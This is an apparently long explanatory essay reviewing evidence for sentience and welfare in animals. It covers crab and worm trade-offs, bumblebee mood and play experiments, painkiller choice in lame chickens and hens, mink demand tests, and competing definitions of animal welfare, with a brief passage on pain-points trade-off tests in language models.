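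That is a good objection to treating pain as a precise amount that an animal weighs against rewards, but a weaker objection to using trade-offs as a marker of sentience. A crab in too much pain to think clearly might still leave a bad shell sooner than a good one. Brown and Birch suggest that pain may belong to an ancient way of making decisions, in which feelings drive an animal's actions without careful thought. They add that perhaps only felt valence could let animals such as invertebrates make these trade-offs. That last suggestion is hard to accept because the worm seems to make them with neither careful thought nor feeling.

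If pain does distort decisions, an animal might demand a larger reward for putting up with a harm while the harm is happening than when it chooses from memory. Brown and Birch propose looking for this in bees. The crab experiments include both kinds of decision, but in different species and with different things at stake, so their results can't be compared directly. The effect may not always go in this direction, because people sometimes accept more pain now to avoid dreading a smaller pain later.

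### Seven ways to make a trade-off

Brown and Birch list seven mechanisms that could produce a trade-off, four of which involve sentience. The table applies each one to a hermit crab that gets a shock in its shell.

| Mechanism | How the crab would decide | Is anything felt? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | It considers how the shock feels alongside other information and works out what to do | Yes |
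| Automatic affective competition | It feels the shock and the appeal of the shell together, and the stronger feeling wins | Yes |
| Attention capture | The two compete before either is felt, and the crab feels and acts on only the winner | Yes |
| Affectively learned habits | Past pleasures and pains have trained it to stay or go | Yes, during the training |
| Unconscious capture | One unfelt state suppresses the other | No |
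| Unconsciously learned habits | An unfelt reward signal has trained it to stay or go | No |
| Fixed decision rule | Evolution has given it a rule for such cases | No |

Cabanac's theory is a version of automatic affective competition. The hungry worm is an example of unconscious capture, because hunger reduces its sensitivity to the barrier. Brown and Birch illustrate the fixed rule with parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids and have to decide when to look for a better patch. A growing urge to move on could prompt them to leave, but wasps of some species seem to leave with a probability that simply depends on how many hosts they have met. This rule works well on average and needs no feeling about the patch.

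Brown and Birch don't regard the list as complete, and an animal could use several of these mechanisms at once. For example, pain might capture most of an animal's attention but leave it some ability to compare the pain with other things.

Experiments could rule out some explanations of how hermit crabs and nematode worms weigh harm against reward. If an animal follows a fixed rule, the rule should fail when researchers pair a harm with an arbitrary colour or place that the animal's ancestors never had to deal with. If pain captures attention, a stronger shock should make the animal worse at an unrelated task.

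Two of the felt mechanisms have close unfelt counterparts. A habit trained by pain could produce exactly the same choices as one trained by an unfelt signal. Attention capture and unconscious capture both involve one state pushing another aside, and it is hard to see what would distinguish them in an animal that can't report its feelings. So experiments on animals may show that a trade-off is flexible, learned and central without showing whether anything is felt. To establish that, researchers would also need to know which of these mechanisms can operate without feeling in people.

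### Which trade-offs count for more

Brown and Birch's answer to the worm is to be more selective about trade-offs. They give more weight to those in which:

- the animal connects good and bad with a representation of things in the world, and not just with a smell or a shock;
- it combines information from several senses, or from different times;
- the choice interacts with attention and memory;
- a fast, central way of deciding takes over from other ways as the harm becomes more intense.

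They think that the trade-offs found so far in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of these features and that those in nematodes have none.

Hermit crabs do well on the first two. When they choose a shell, they take account of its size, weight, fit and colour, and can judge it by sight, by touch or from memory. Their preferences also depend on whether the local predators crush shells or peel them open. Brown and Birch think a shocked crab weighs the shock against an overall evaluation of this kind. They may well be right, but the shock experiments varied only the shell species and the smell of the water, so the results don't show how much of this evaluation goes into the decision to leave the shell.

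Also, nobody has shown that these features go with feeling rather than with complicated processing in general, even though they exclude the worm and fit animals like us. A person with blindsight can reach around an obstacle he says he can't see, so his brain must represent it in some way. DeGrazia's self-driving car combines information from several sensors to identify what is on the road, and it has to balance speed against the risk of a crash.

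Researchers have given language models a similar test. Keeling and colleagues (2024) had several models play a game for points and found that some gave up points to avoid pain or gain pleasure described in the prompt, depending on its intensity. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) tried the game on Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google. It almost always avoided the highest-scoring choice when the prompt attached pain to it, so there was little sign that it was weighing pain against points. Bianco and Shiller could also shift the model's preferences by altering internal activity that distinguished pain from pleasure. But Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that researchers haven't yet tested language models for important aspects of valence, and that existing experiments don't separate valence from preferences or role-play. Unlike crabs, language models also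 learn from human writing, which is full of people giving things up to avoid pain, so a model could reproduce the pattern from text without feeling anything.

Brown and Birch concede that trade-offs are not strong evidence by themselves. In place of the original marker, they defend the narrower idea that certain kinds of trade-off are worth looking for. For now, the concession seems more important than the defence. They explain well why a crab's choice should count for more than a worm's, but they have not yet explained how much more it should count.

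Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of animals that feel would make some kind of trade-off, and that 60% of animals that don't feel would too. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so seeing crabs make a trade-off should raise an observer's confidence that they are sentient from 20% to about 27%. The richer trade-off Brown and Birch describe would raise that confidence further if it were much rarer in animals that don't feel, but nobody knows how rare it is in them.

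Brown and Birch also say that trade-offs can be valuable in combination with other evidence, which is true if that evidence is independent. Hermit crabs hold on to good shells, stay in their shells when they smell a predator, and accept a new shell more quickly after a shock, but a single system for judging shells could produce all three behaviors without any feeling. Another experiment with shells and shocks would therefore add less than evidence of a different kind, such as signs that a good or bad event changes how an animal responds to unrelated things.

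## Bumblebees and the evidence for pleasure

An unexpected drop of sugar changes how a bumblebee responds to unrelated things. Some researchers think this is because the sugar puts the bee in something like a good mood. Most tests of animal sentience are tests for pain, but evidence of pleasure would be just as good, because a creature that enjoyed things and never suffered would still be sentient.

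Eating is poor evidence of pleasure, because an animal needs food whether or not it enjoys eating. Researchers have therefore tested whether a reward changes how bees judge something unrelated, and whether bees repeat an activity that earns them no reward.

### A drop of sugar before a decision

People in a bad mood tend to expect the worst in ambiguous situations. In 2016 Cwyn Solvi, Luigi Baciadonna and Lars Chittka used this idea to test bumblebees. They trained 24 bees to find sugar water in a cylinder under a placard of one colour, such as blue. A green placard on the other side of the arena marked a cylinder of plain water, which the bees learned not to enter.

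Half the bees then got a drop of stronger sugar solution, less than 5% of what a bee's stomach holds, on their way into the arena. The researchers showed all the bees placards with colours and positions between those used in training. Bees that had drunk the drop were quicker to enter the cylinder under the middle placard. The two groups did not differ significantly at the other placards, including the two they had been trained on.

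Bees also recovered faster from a fright after drinking the drop. The researchers held each of 35 bees under a sponge for three seconds to imitate an ambush by a crab spider. Bees that had drunk the drop beforehand went back to foraging sooner.

To find out what produces the effect, the researchers gave bees one of three drugs, each blocking a different chemical signal in the brain, with 20 bees per drug. Only the dopamine blocker made sugar-fed bees slower to resume foraging after the attack. Bees given this blocker but no sugar took about as long as untreated bees without sugar, so the drug wasn't simply making the attack worse. The blocker also made sugar-fed bees slower to approach the middle placard.

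The drug results show that the effect depends on dopamine, but they don't show that the effect is pleasure. In rats, dopamine has more to do with wanting a reward than with liking it. Dopamine may also play a different role in bees. *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases* (Bateson, Desire and colleagues, 2011) cites work linking dopamine in honeybees to learning about punishment, and another chemical, octopamine, to reward. The paper's own experiment found pessimism rather than optimism, as honeybees that had been shaken vigorously were more likely to treat an ambiguous smell as a bad one.

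### Optimism without feeling

The sugar might simply have made the bees more active. It warmed their bodies, a sign of a faster metabolism, but in a separate test sugar-fed bees flew no faster and reached a feeder no sooner than the others.

Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa (2017), in *Do Insects Have Emotions?*, suggest that the sugar increased the bees' appetite for more. Solvi and colleagues had tried to rule out a similar explanation, that sugar made the bees generally more likely to expect a reward. They trained another 24 bees to find sugar under a blue placard and then showed them two placards that were new in colour and position. Sugar-fed bees approached these no faster than the other bees did. However, none of these 24 bees had learned that some placards mean plain water, so they differed from the original bees in their training as well as in the placards they saw.

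That difference in training may matter a lot. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, Strang and Muth (2023) gave bumblebees a choice of flowers in six colours, from green (A) to blue (F). The bees had learned that C held sugar and F held water. The table shows how much a drop of sugar changed a bee's first 20 visits, on average.

| Colour | Change in visits after the drop |
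|---|---|
| A | −0.5 |
| B | −1.5 |
| C (sugar in training) | −1.1 |
| D | +1.6 |
| E | +1.2 |
| F (water in training) | +0.3 |

Only the increase at D was statistically significant, though the decrease at B came close. Animals that learn to tell a good colour from a bad one often come to favour shades on the far side of the good one, away from the bad one, an effect psychologists call peak shift. The drop of sugar seems to have weakened this effect, so that the bees' choices shifted back towards the colours in between. When Strang and Muth changed the training in ways that removed peak shift, the drop did not affect which flowers the bees chose. One change was to train the bees on the sugar colour alone, much as Solvi and colleagues had done in their control experiment.

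Strang and Muth argue that a bigger appetite would have drawn bees to B as well as to D. This argument is weaker than it looks, because they counted a fixed number of visits, so extra visits to D and E meant fewer to other colours. But their results are still a problem for using the test to measure mood. The same drop should have pleased the bees equally in all three experiments, yet it changed their choices in only one.

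A bee could also be optimistic without feeling anything. Suppose it first estimates how likely a flower is to hold sugar from how plentiful sugar has been lately, and an unexpected drop of sugar raises that starting estimate from 50% to 70%. In this invented example, each training colour changes the odds by a factor of 99, and the halfway colour doesn't change them.

| Colour | Estimate without the drop | Estimate after the drop |
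|---|---|---|
| Sugar in training | 99% | 99.6% |
| Halfway | 50% | 70% |
| Water in training | 1% | 2.3% |

The drop makes a large difference only at the halfway colour, which is the pattern Solvi and colleagues found. *Shared feelings?* (Mendl 2026) suggests that moods may work in roughly this way, by carrying recent experience into decisions about ambiguous things. If so, a bee's optimism may consist of a raised expectation of reward, and the two explanations don't really compete. The calculation works equally well with or without a feeling.

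*The exploration of consciousness in insects*, a recent review, defends the emotional interpretation by pointing out that motivation is itself a mental state. This is true, but a mental state need not be felt, so the point doesn't help much. The review also cites a newer experiment in which an emotion-like bias explained the results better than motivation or attention did. But "emotion-like" describes what the state does, which leaves open whether it feels like anything.

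### Catching a good mood from another bee

Romero-González, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *Positive affective contagion in bumble bees*, tested whether one bee's state can spread to another. They first repeated the sugar experiment with artificial flowers and got the same result. They then used a T-shaped maze, with 48 bees in each group, to check whether general arousal could explain it. In a blue maze, for example, a bee would find rich sugar in the right arm, and in a green maze it would find weaker sugar in the left. When the colour was in between, bees that had just drunk a drop of sugar tended to choose the arm associated with the richer sugar. General arousal might make a bee run faster, but it wouldn't explain this preference for one arm.

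In the main experiment, a bee that had drunk no sugar spent 30 seconds with another bee in the tunnel before entering the arena. Each row of the table describes a separate group of 24.

| What happened in the tunnel | Quicker to visit ambiguous flowers? |
|---|---|
| The bee drank sugar itself | Yes |
| It met a bee that had just drunk sugar | Yes |
| It met a bee that had not | No |
| It met a sugar-fed bee in the dark | No |
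| It saw a sugar-fed bee through a long transparent partition | Yes |
| It saw a sugar-fed bee through a short transparent partition | No |

The bees in the dark could touch and smell each other, so touch and smell are not enough to spread the effect. The long partition prevented contact, so the sugar-fed bee can't have passed on any food. The effect did not appear with the short partition, which is puzzling because the bees could see each other through that one too. Romero-González and colleagues think bees need a close view, and that the long partition forced them nearer together. Mendl points out that they could check this by measuring how long the bees spent close to each other.

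Fei Peng, one of the researchers, said in an email to the news site New Atlas, quoted by Refractor, that the results indicate a change of mood, not arousal or copying. He is probably right about copying, since the bees met away from the flowers and there was no choice to copy. But a lively nestmate may also be a sign that good food is available. Adding rich sugar to a colony can send bees out to forage, so a bee would benefit from expecting better food when it sees another bee that has just fed. The maze doesn't rule this out, because a bee that expected richer sugar would choose the same arm as a bee in a good mood.

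### Rolling balls for nothing

Bumblebees also roll small wooden balls for no obvious reason. Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022), in *Do bumble bees play?*, gave 45 bees a clear path from their nest to unlimited food. Nine balls that could roll lay on one side of the path, and nine that were stuck down lay on the other. Over 18 days the researchers recorded 910 rolls. Some bees rolled a ball only once, and one did it 117 times.

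Before their first roll, bees entered the two side areas about equally often. Afterwards, they entered the area with loose balls 1,467 times and the other area 952 times, so they weren't attracted only by how the balls looked.

The researchers considered several practical explanations for the ball rolling. The bees did not seem to be looking for food, because none extended its tongue to feed from the balls, and most kept rolling balls on later days after they had found the real food. They also did not seem to be clearing a path, because they rolled balls in various directions, including towards the path. Males never tried to mate with the balls. Young bees rolled more balls than old ones, much as young mammals play more than adults.

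To test whether rolling was rewarding in itself, the researchers let 42 other bees walk to their food through a yellow or a blue chamber, only one of which contained balls. They later offered each bee both chambers, empty, and recorded which it entered first. Bees tended to choose the colour of the chamber that had contained balls (p = 0.026), although they also had a general preference for yellow. The other chamber had been empty during training, so this test can't distinguish a liking for rolling balls from a liking for places with objects in them. The experiment with the stuck balls gives some reason to think the rolling matters.

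Galpayage Dona and colleagues suggest that rolling balls has "actual hedonic value" for bees. But the experiment with coloured chambers shows only that something about the balls acted as a reward. A reward signal in the brain could make a bee repeat a movement, and return to the place where it made it, without any pleasure. Lamb's volunteers, for example, worked for a dose of morphine that they couldn't tell from a placebo.

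Rolling balls may also be useful later. *Spontaneous problem-solving in bumble bees* (Bownds, 2026) reproduces *Science*'s summary of an experiment by Bhambore and colleagues in which bees could reach a flower only by using a ball as a tool. Bees that had already played with a ball and visited the flower worked out how to use the ball without training. If handling objects teaches bees things they can use later, natural selection could have favored bees that find it rewarding. Rolling balls could still be pleasant, since eating is both useful and pleasant, but its apparent pointlessness is weaker evidence of fun than it first seems.

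The ball-rolling study still adds to the evidence from the optimism studies, because a bee's expectations about sugar don't explain why it would leave a clear path to food to roll a ball. Explaining both findings without pleasure would require either a separate unfelt process for each or a general reward system that produces both behaviors. Such a system is quite plausible, so the two findings are not fully independent evidence.

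### Hot sugar or cool sugar

Bees will also put up with heat for better food. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) offered each bee two pairs of feeders, marked by different colours. One pair always held 40% sugar solution, and the other held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. The bees first foraged with every feeder at room temperature. After a break, the researchers heated the pair that always held 40% sugar to 55°C.

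When all four feeders held 40% sugar solution, heating two of them reduced their share of visits from 50% to 30%. So the bees avoided the heat, but not very strongly. The weaker the sugar solution in the cool feeders, the more the bees fed from the hot ones.

The researchers think the bees decided from memory, because a bee can't taste the sugar until it has landed. The average number of landings without feeding fell from 2.45 per bee on the first trip to 1.09 on the last. Brown and Birch describe a follow-up in which the feeders were empty and bees still landed on them in the same pattern. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* adds that the heat was also off, so only the colours could guide them. The follow-up is the better test of memory, but it involved only ten bees.

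The bees' use of memory makes a fixed reaction to heat an unlikely explanation, but habit could still have played a part. Bees whose alternative was 10% sugar had spent the whole unheated stage learning to prefer the colour that marked 40% sugar, while bees offered 40% sugar at every feeder had no reason to prefer either colour. Some of the first group's willingness to accept heat may therefore have been a preference formed before the heating began. Starting with heated feeders for half the bees would help show how much.

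Nityananda and a colleague criticised the experiment, using a model to work out which features would show a real trade-off in bees. Gibbons and colleagues published a reply defending their main result. Even if they are right, the general objection to trade-off evidence still applies, because an animal might weigh harm against reward without feeling either.

### Injured honeybees and morphine

If injured bees are in pain, they might choose a painkiller when they can get one. Rats with arthritis drink a solution containing a painkiller, while healthy rats prefer sugar water. Groening, Venini and Srinivasan (2017), in *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees*, tested honeybees in a similar way, in two experiments with 540 bees each. They put a tight metal clip on one leg of half the bees in the first experiment and cut off the end of one leg of half the bees in the second.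 For four days, the bees, caged in groups of five, could drink sugar solution with or without morphine.

The clip made no difference to how much morphine solution the bees drank. Amputated bees drank more of it than uninjured ones, 0.25 grams compared with 0.20, but they also drank more overall, and morphine solution made up about 30% of the total in every group. Groening and colleagues conclude that the amputated bees were probably not seeking relief and needed extra energy to fight infection.

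In *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, those who argue for insect pain reply that insects lack the receptors that detect morphine in vertebrates. However, Groening and colleagues cite experiments in which injected morphine made honeybees less likely to sting after an electric shock, and a drug that blocks morphine in vertebrates reversed the effect. Morphine therefore seems to affect bees, perhaps through other receptors.

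The defenders' other reply is stronger. The two feeders were available at the same time, and morphine takes time to work, so a bee that drank from both had little chance to learn which one had helped. Morphine also tastes bitter. The clip may not have hurt much, since most bees behaved as usual while wearing it, although a few tried to remove it and some lost part of the leg. A bee in pain could easily have failed this test, so the result is only weak evidence against bee pain.

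### Walking on damaged legs

Eisemann, Jorgensen, Merritt and colleagues argued against insect pain in *Do insects feel pain?* (1984). They reported that some insects keep walking normally on damaged legs, and argued that insects rely on rigid, programmed responses and don't protect injured parts of the body. Rowe, summarising a reply by Meghan Barrett and Bob Fischer, writes that this short article has become the main evidence people offer that insects feel no pain.

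People sometimes add that insects have no nociceptors. Researchers have since found them in several insects, and Eisemann and colleagues had themselves called their apparent absence "of doubtful significance", in a passage quoted in Reducing Suffering's *Which Stimuli Are Painful to Invertebrates?*

Defenders have also found insects that do respond to their injuries. Tobacco hornworm caterpillars tend the exact spot where a leg is hurt. Fruit flies that have lost a leg try to escape from a surface at 38°C, while uninjured flies wait until 42°C, according to Asterisk's *The case for insect consciousness*. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* provides evidence that bees protect themselves after a harmful stimulus, which DeGrazia had found lacking in 2020. Some insects carry on eating while badly injured, but hunger also dampens reactions to harm in chickens,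 cats and rats.

These findings refute the claim that insects never tend their wounds, but they are weaker evidence of pain, because rats without a forebrain also lick their injuries. An insect putting its full weight on a crushed foot is still some evidence that the foot doesn't hurt. But the observations were anecdotal and limited to particular injuries in particular species, so they provide little evidence about whether bumblebees can feel pain, and none about whether they can feel pleasure.

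### Rules for farmed and laboratory insects

Galpayage Dona and colleagues needed no licence for their experiments because no legislation protected bumblebees, but they still kept their bees well fed and handled them as little as possible. The European Union's directive on animals in research covers octopuses and their relatives. *Honeybee Sentience*, a paper on EU welfare policy, argues that honeybees' trade-offs meet the sort of criteria used for those animals.

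Farming involves far more insects. In *Insects may feel pain, says growing evidence*, Chittka and Gibbons estimate that people kill at least a trillion a year for food and animal feed, compared with about 79 billion mammals and birds. The usual methods include extreme heat and cold, often after starvation. When so many insects are killed, even a small chance that they suffer is a reason to look for quicker ways to kill them.

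How small the chance is depends on the species. The best evidence comes from adult bees, which forage over long distances and learn about flowers, and it may not apply to fly larvae raised in trays. Farmers who keep bees for honey or pollination have less reason to dismiss the chance. If bees enjoy things as well as suffer, treating them well would also mean giving them something to do. Galpayage Dona and colleagues couldn't rule out that their bees rolled balls because the laboratory lacked the stimulation of their natural surroundings.

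## Lame chickens and measuring welfare by what animals choose

Most scientists who study animal pain accept that chickens can feel it, though *Do Laying Hens with Keel Bone Fractures Experience Pain?* notes that opposing views remain. Even Key, who denies that fish feel pain, thinks birds have the kind of brain circuitry that feeling requires. If chickens are sentient, the feeling-based account implies that their welfare depends on how life feels to them.

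Growth is a poor guide to welfare. Breeders have selected broilers, chickens raised for meat, to reach slaughter weight in five or six weeks. Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* explains that these breeds turn feed into meat more efficiently but have more health problems. One of these is lameness. *Thermal nociception as a measure of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug effectiveness* (Caplen, Baker and colleagues, 2013) cites a figure of almost 30% for lameness among intensively reared broilers in Britain.

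### Being able to suffer and suffering now

A chicken that can feel pain isn't always in pain. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, ask whether a species can have a bad experience, whether a particular animal is having one now, how much of a burden the experience is, and how confident anyone can be about the answers. A broiler may limp because its joint hurts, or because the shape of its leg makes walking awkward but not painful.

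A hen's response to beak trimming can change over time even though the injury stays the same. Farmers cut off the tips of hens' beaks to stop them injuring each other. *Pain issues in poultry* (Gentle, 2011) describes an experiment in which hens pecked at an attractive target about as often six hours after trimming as before it, but significantly less after 26 hours. Recordings from the nerve that serves the beak showed a burst of activity at the cut, lasting up to 48 seconds, and then nothing abnormal for four and a half hours. People with deep burns sometimes have a similar period without pain. Someone who knew only that a hen was sentient and had a fresh wound would probably have guessed wrongly that it was in pain six hours after trimming.

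Watching an animal closely doesn't settle whether it is in pain either. Sinmez and colleagues cite a review of 20 scales for scoring pain in farm animals, 13 of which had low or very low overall evidence supporting them. Pain is especially hard to detect in broilers because even those that aren't lame spend about 80% of their time sitting.

### Feed with a painkiller in it

In *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens* (2000), Danbury and colleagues took lame and sound broilers from commercial flocks and trained them to tell apart two feeds of different colours, one of which contained carprofen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. They then offered both feeds at once and let the birds choose.

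In a first study, the researchers varied the concentration of the drug, carprofen, in the feed. Birds that ate more medicated feed had more carprofen in their blood, and lame birds walked better as the dose rose. Lame birds also tended to eat more of the drug than sound ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a second study, which used a single concentration, the difference was significant. The lamer the birds were, the larger the share of medicated feed in their diet.

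The comparison with sound birds makes this persuasive. If carprofen had tasted good, or chickens had liked the colour, sound birds should have eaten as much of it as the lame birds did. The link with the severity of lameness also fits the idea that the lame birds were treating pain.

Caplen and colleagues point out three problems, though. Birds differed in how much they ate, individual birds' lameness changed during the trial, and by the end lame birds had no more carprofen in their blood than the others. The blood samples may have reflected only what the birds had eaten recently, but one would still expect birds that were dosing themselves to have more of the drug in their blood.

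Chickens can also choose food that corrects a bodily problem that may not hurt. *Self-selection of analgesic drugs by broiler chickens* (1997), a conference abstract, mentions that heat-stressed broilers prefer feed of a colour they have learned to associate with vitamin C, which they need more of in the heat. The vitamin may make them feel better, but a system that steers a bird towards whatever improves its condition might work without any feeling. Such a system might also lead lame birds to choose carprofen, since the drug improves the condition of an inflamed joint.

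### Why later experiments disagree

Siegel, Gustin and Katanbaf repeated the feed-choice test in 2011 and did not replicate the result, according to *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens' performance* (Hothersall, Caplen and colleagues, 2016). Experiments on how lame broilers move after receiving painkillers have also produced mixed results.

McGeown and colleagues reported the clearest success in *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens* (1999). Lame birds took about 34 seconds to get through an obstacle course without carprofen and 18 seconds with it. Sound birds took about 11 seconds with or without the drug.

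Knowledge Scotland's *Evidence of pain in broiler chickens* (2012) reports a much larger experiment with no consistent results. The researchers gave 384 broilers either salt water or meloxicam, a drug similar to carprofen. In one test, the birds chose between a side of the pen with food, where small pegs in the floor stopped them from sitting, and a side without food, where they could sit. A bird with sore legs should prefer to sit, and a painkiller should make it choose the food instead. The drug had no consistent effect on the birds' choices or on how they walked.

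Different causes of lameness probably explain some of the disagreement. Gentle suggests that flocks in different experiments had different leg diseases, some painful and some not. The Scottish researchers examined their birds after death and found problems likely to be painful in 34.4% of one strain and 11.5% of the other. Suppose a painkiller makes a bird in pain 16 seconds faster on McGeown's course and has no effect on the rest. The average improvement would be 5.5 seconds in the first strain and less than 2 seconds in the second, and an experiment could easily miss effects that small.

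The severity of lameness matters too. On the usual gait scale, 0 is a normal walk and 5 is a bird that can't walk. Tahamtani, Herskin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of mobility and pain in broiler chickens with identifiable gait defects*, selected 192 birds that scored 0 or 2, so none was seriously lame. They gave the birds carprofen in one chamber or salt water in another, and the birds later showed no preference for the chamber where they had received the drug. Riber, Herskin and colleagues (2020), in *Are changes in behavior of fast-growing broilers with slight gait impairment*, filmed birds from the same experiment in their home pens. Carprofen changed some of their behaviour regardless of gait score. Many birds in both groups also scored 1 on later days, so the groups differed less than planned, though their average scores were still 0.80 and 1.62.

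The right dose is also uncertain. Hothersall and colleagues put Danbury's at 4 milligrams per kilogram, while other work on laying hens concluded that at least 30 milligrams per kilogram by injection was needed to reduce signs of pain. McGeown's lame birds sped up on 1 milligram per kilogram. If Danbury's dose was barely enough to work, small differences in appetite or leg disease might determine whether birds learn to prefer the medicated feed. That could explain the failed replication, but it is a guess.

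Hothersall and colleagues' own experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether a drug helps lame birds by reducing pain or by reducing swelling. They stood birds in four centimetres of tepid water, which broilers don't like sitting in, and timed how long they stayed on their feet. Lame birds stood for longer after carprofen or meloxicam, though neither drug made them cross an obstacle more often. Both drugs reduce inflammation, so the birds' joints may have worked better. Butorphanol, an opioid that relieves pain without affecting inflammation, didn't make the birds stand for longer, but it also seemed to make them sleepy.

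Better evidence that birds seek relief comes from laying hens, which often break the keel, the large bone that anchors the flight muscles. Nasr, Browne and colleagues (2013), in *Positive affective state induced by opioid analgesia in laying hens*, trained 35 hens with broken keels and 12 without to associate one place with butorphanol and another with salt water. The injured hens came to prefer the place where they had received the drug, and the uninjured hens did not. Neither reduced swelling nor a general liking for opioids can explain this. Walters recommended this kind of test for fish. The result suggests that part of the problem with the broiler experiments is that broilers limp for too many different reasons.

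### Mink that push weighted doors

Choosing one feed over another shows which the animal prefers but not by how much. A hen might prefer wheat to barley without being any worse off on barley. To find out how much something matters to an animal, researchers test how hard it will work, or what it will give up, to get it.

In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (2001), Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Clare Clarebrough gave 16 mink access to seven compartments. Six held different resources: a shallow pool, a raised platform, a second nest, a tunnel, toys, and a changing supply of new objects. The seventh was empty. The mink had to push open a door to enter each compartment, and the researchers gradually made the doors heavier, up to 1.25 kilograms.

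The fall in visits as the price rises gives the demand for each compartment. Economists summarise it as an elasticity:

elasticity = ln(visits at high price / visits at low price) / ln(high price / low price)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. These figures are invented:

| Weight on the door | Visits to the pool | Visits to the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 kg | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 kg | 18 | 10 |
| 1 kg | 16 | 4 |

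With the lightest door, the pool and the tunnel look equally popular. Between the lightest and heaviest doors, the elasticity is −0.16 for the pool and −1.16 for the tunnel. A figure near zero means that the animal visits almost as often when the door gets heavier. The mink in this example pushes more than three times as much total weight for the pool with the heaviest door as with the lightest. For the tunnel, it pushes slightly less in total with the heaviest door than with the lightest.

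Although farmers had bred their ancestors in cages for some 70 generations, the real mink valued the pool most. They worked hardest to reach it, and making it harder to reach deterred them least. The researchers then shut them out of particular compartments for a day. Without the pool, the stress hormone cortisol in their urine rose by about a third, much as it did without food. Losing the second nest or the empty compartment had no comparable effect.

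Counting visits can be misleading. When doors get heavier, mink visit less often but stay longer each time, so the number of visits may fall sharply while total swimming time hardly changes. Effort is also more direct evidence of wanting than of liking. Lamb's volunteers, for example, pressed a lever thousands of times for morphine they couldn't tell from a placebo. The cortisol result helps because it shows that going without the pool disturbed the mink's bodies, but stress hormones also rise in anaesthetised patients.

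### When a choice is a poor guide

Animals can also choose things that make their lives worse. The parents of broilers carry the same genes for rapid growth but have to live long enough to breed. If they eat as much as they want, they become obese, lay fewer fertile eggs and die younger, so farmers ration their food, which leaves them hungry. If a rationed hen is offered more food, she will take it. Her choice is good evidence that she is hungry now, but very little evidence about which diet would give her the better life.

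Drugs raise a similar worry. *"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* points out that researchers normally use self-administration to test whether a drug is likely to be abused. A rat that keeps taking an opioid may be relieving pain, or it may be addicted. One way to distinguish pain relief from addiction is to compare animals with different injuries. Rodents with inflammation drank more of the opioid fentanyl than healthy ones, but those with nerve damage, which opioids relieve less well, did not. Addiction is also less of a concern with carprofen, which isn't an opioid.

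An animal's choices also depend on its past experience. In the 1970s the Oxford biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins offered hens a choice between a battery cage and an outdoor run. Hens that had lived in cages tended to choose the cage at first, but switched to the run after spending some time in it. The first trial alone could have suggested that hens like battery cages. Choices also depend on current need. Feed-restricted broiler breeders have preferred a pen where they used to eat their fill, but only if they were hungry on the day of the test.

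Choices can still help measure welfare, but the animal should know its options, and researchers should test it in more than one state and check its choices against what happens to it afterwards.

### Health, feeling and natural living

David Fraser and colleagues distinguished three ideas of animal welfare in 1997. The first is that animals should feel well. The second is that their bodies should function well, which means health, growth, reproduction and coping with stress. The third is that they should be able to live in a way that suits their nature.

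The three ideas of welfare usually agree, because sick animals tend to feel ill and thwarted ones tend to feel frustrated. In *Positive impacts of a covered veranda on broiler chicken welfare*, broilers with a veranda walked and ran more than those kept indoors, and ate the same amount of feed. Moderate hock sores affected 1.3% of the birds with a veranda and 15.3% of those without. Someone who holds any of the three ideas can approve of the veranda, unless they think it costs too much.

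A pregnant sow kept in a stall can't turn around, and she may spend most of her nearly four-month pregnancy there. But other sows don't steal her food or bite her, as happens when farmers keep sows in groups. In 1997 a scientific committee advising the European Union concluded that even the best stalls cause serious welfare problems. Four years later an Australian review by Barnett and colleagues, drawing on much of the same research, concluded that both stalls and groups could meet sows' needs. Fraser has argued that the conclusions differed largely because the reviewers meant different things by welfare. The Australians relied mainly on measures of functioning, such as injuries and stress hormones, while the European committee gave more weight to frustration and to behaviour that sows in stalls can't perform.

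For someone who cares about natural living, keeping a sow in a stall is wrong almost by definition, since pigs root, explore and live in groups. On the feeling-based account, it depends on whether months of frustration in a stall feel worse than fights and fear in a group, which may depend on how much space, straw and food the group has. This makes the account harder to apply, but it seems to focus on the right thing. Parasites and freezing nights are natural too, but that is no reason to expose pigs to them. Good functioning matters to a sow mostly because illness and injury feel bad or lead to things that do.

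A hen with a tumour that causes no symptoms is a harder case. Her body is already failing, but on a strict feeling-based view she is no worse off until the tumour hurts her or cuts short a life she was enjoying. Some people will think this view leaves something out.

### Dawkins on doing without consciousness

Dawkins thinks welfare science shouldn't wait for an explanation of consciousness. In *Why Animals Matter* (2012) she argues that nobody knows how brains produce consciousness, and that arguments for better treatment that depend on animals being conscious won't persuade anyone who doubts that they are. She proposes asking whether the animals are healthy and whether they have what they want. Researchers can check health with post-mortems, and can test what animals want by measuring how heavy a door they will push open to get it. She doesn't deny that animals feel, and anyone who believes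 they do can take the same results as evidence about their feelings.

This is sensible advice for researchers. A lame broiler is unhealthy whether or not its leg hurts, and farmers who would dismiss talk of chicken suffering may still care about dead birds. A feeling-based assessment would use much of the same evidence anyway.

The usual objection to Dawkins's two questions is that they don't explain why an animal's wants should matter. A self-driving car has goals, and a hungry nematode will cross a dangerous barrier to reach the smell of food. If having wants were enough, we would owe something to both. She can answer that she is offering a way to measure welfare, not a theory of who deserves it. But then we need another reason to measure it in chickens and not in cars, and the obvious candidate is that chickens can feel.

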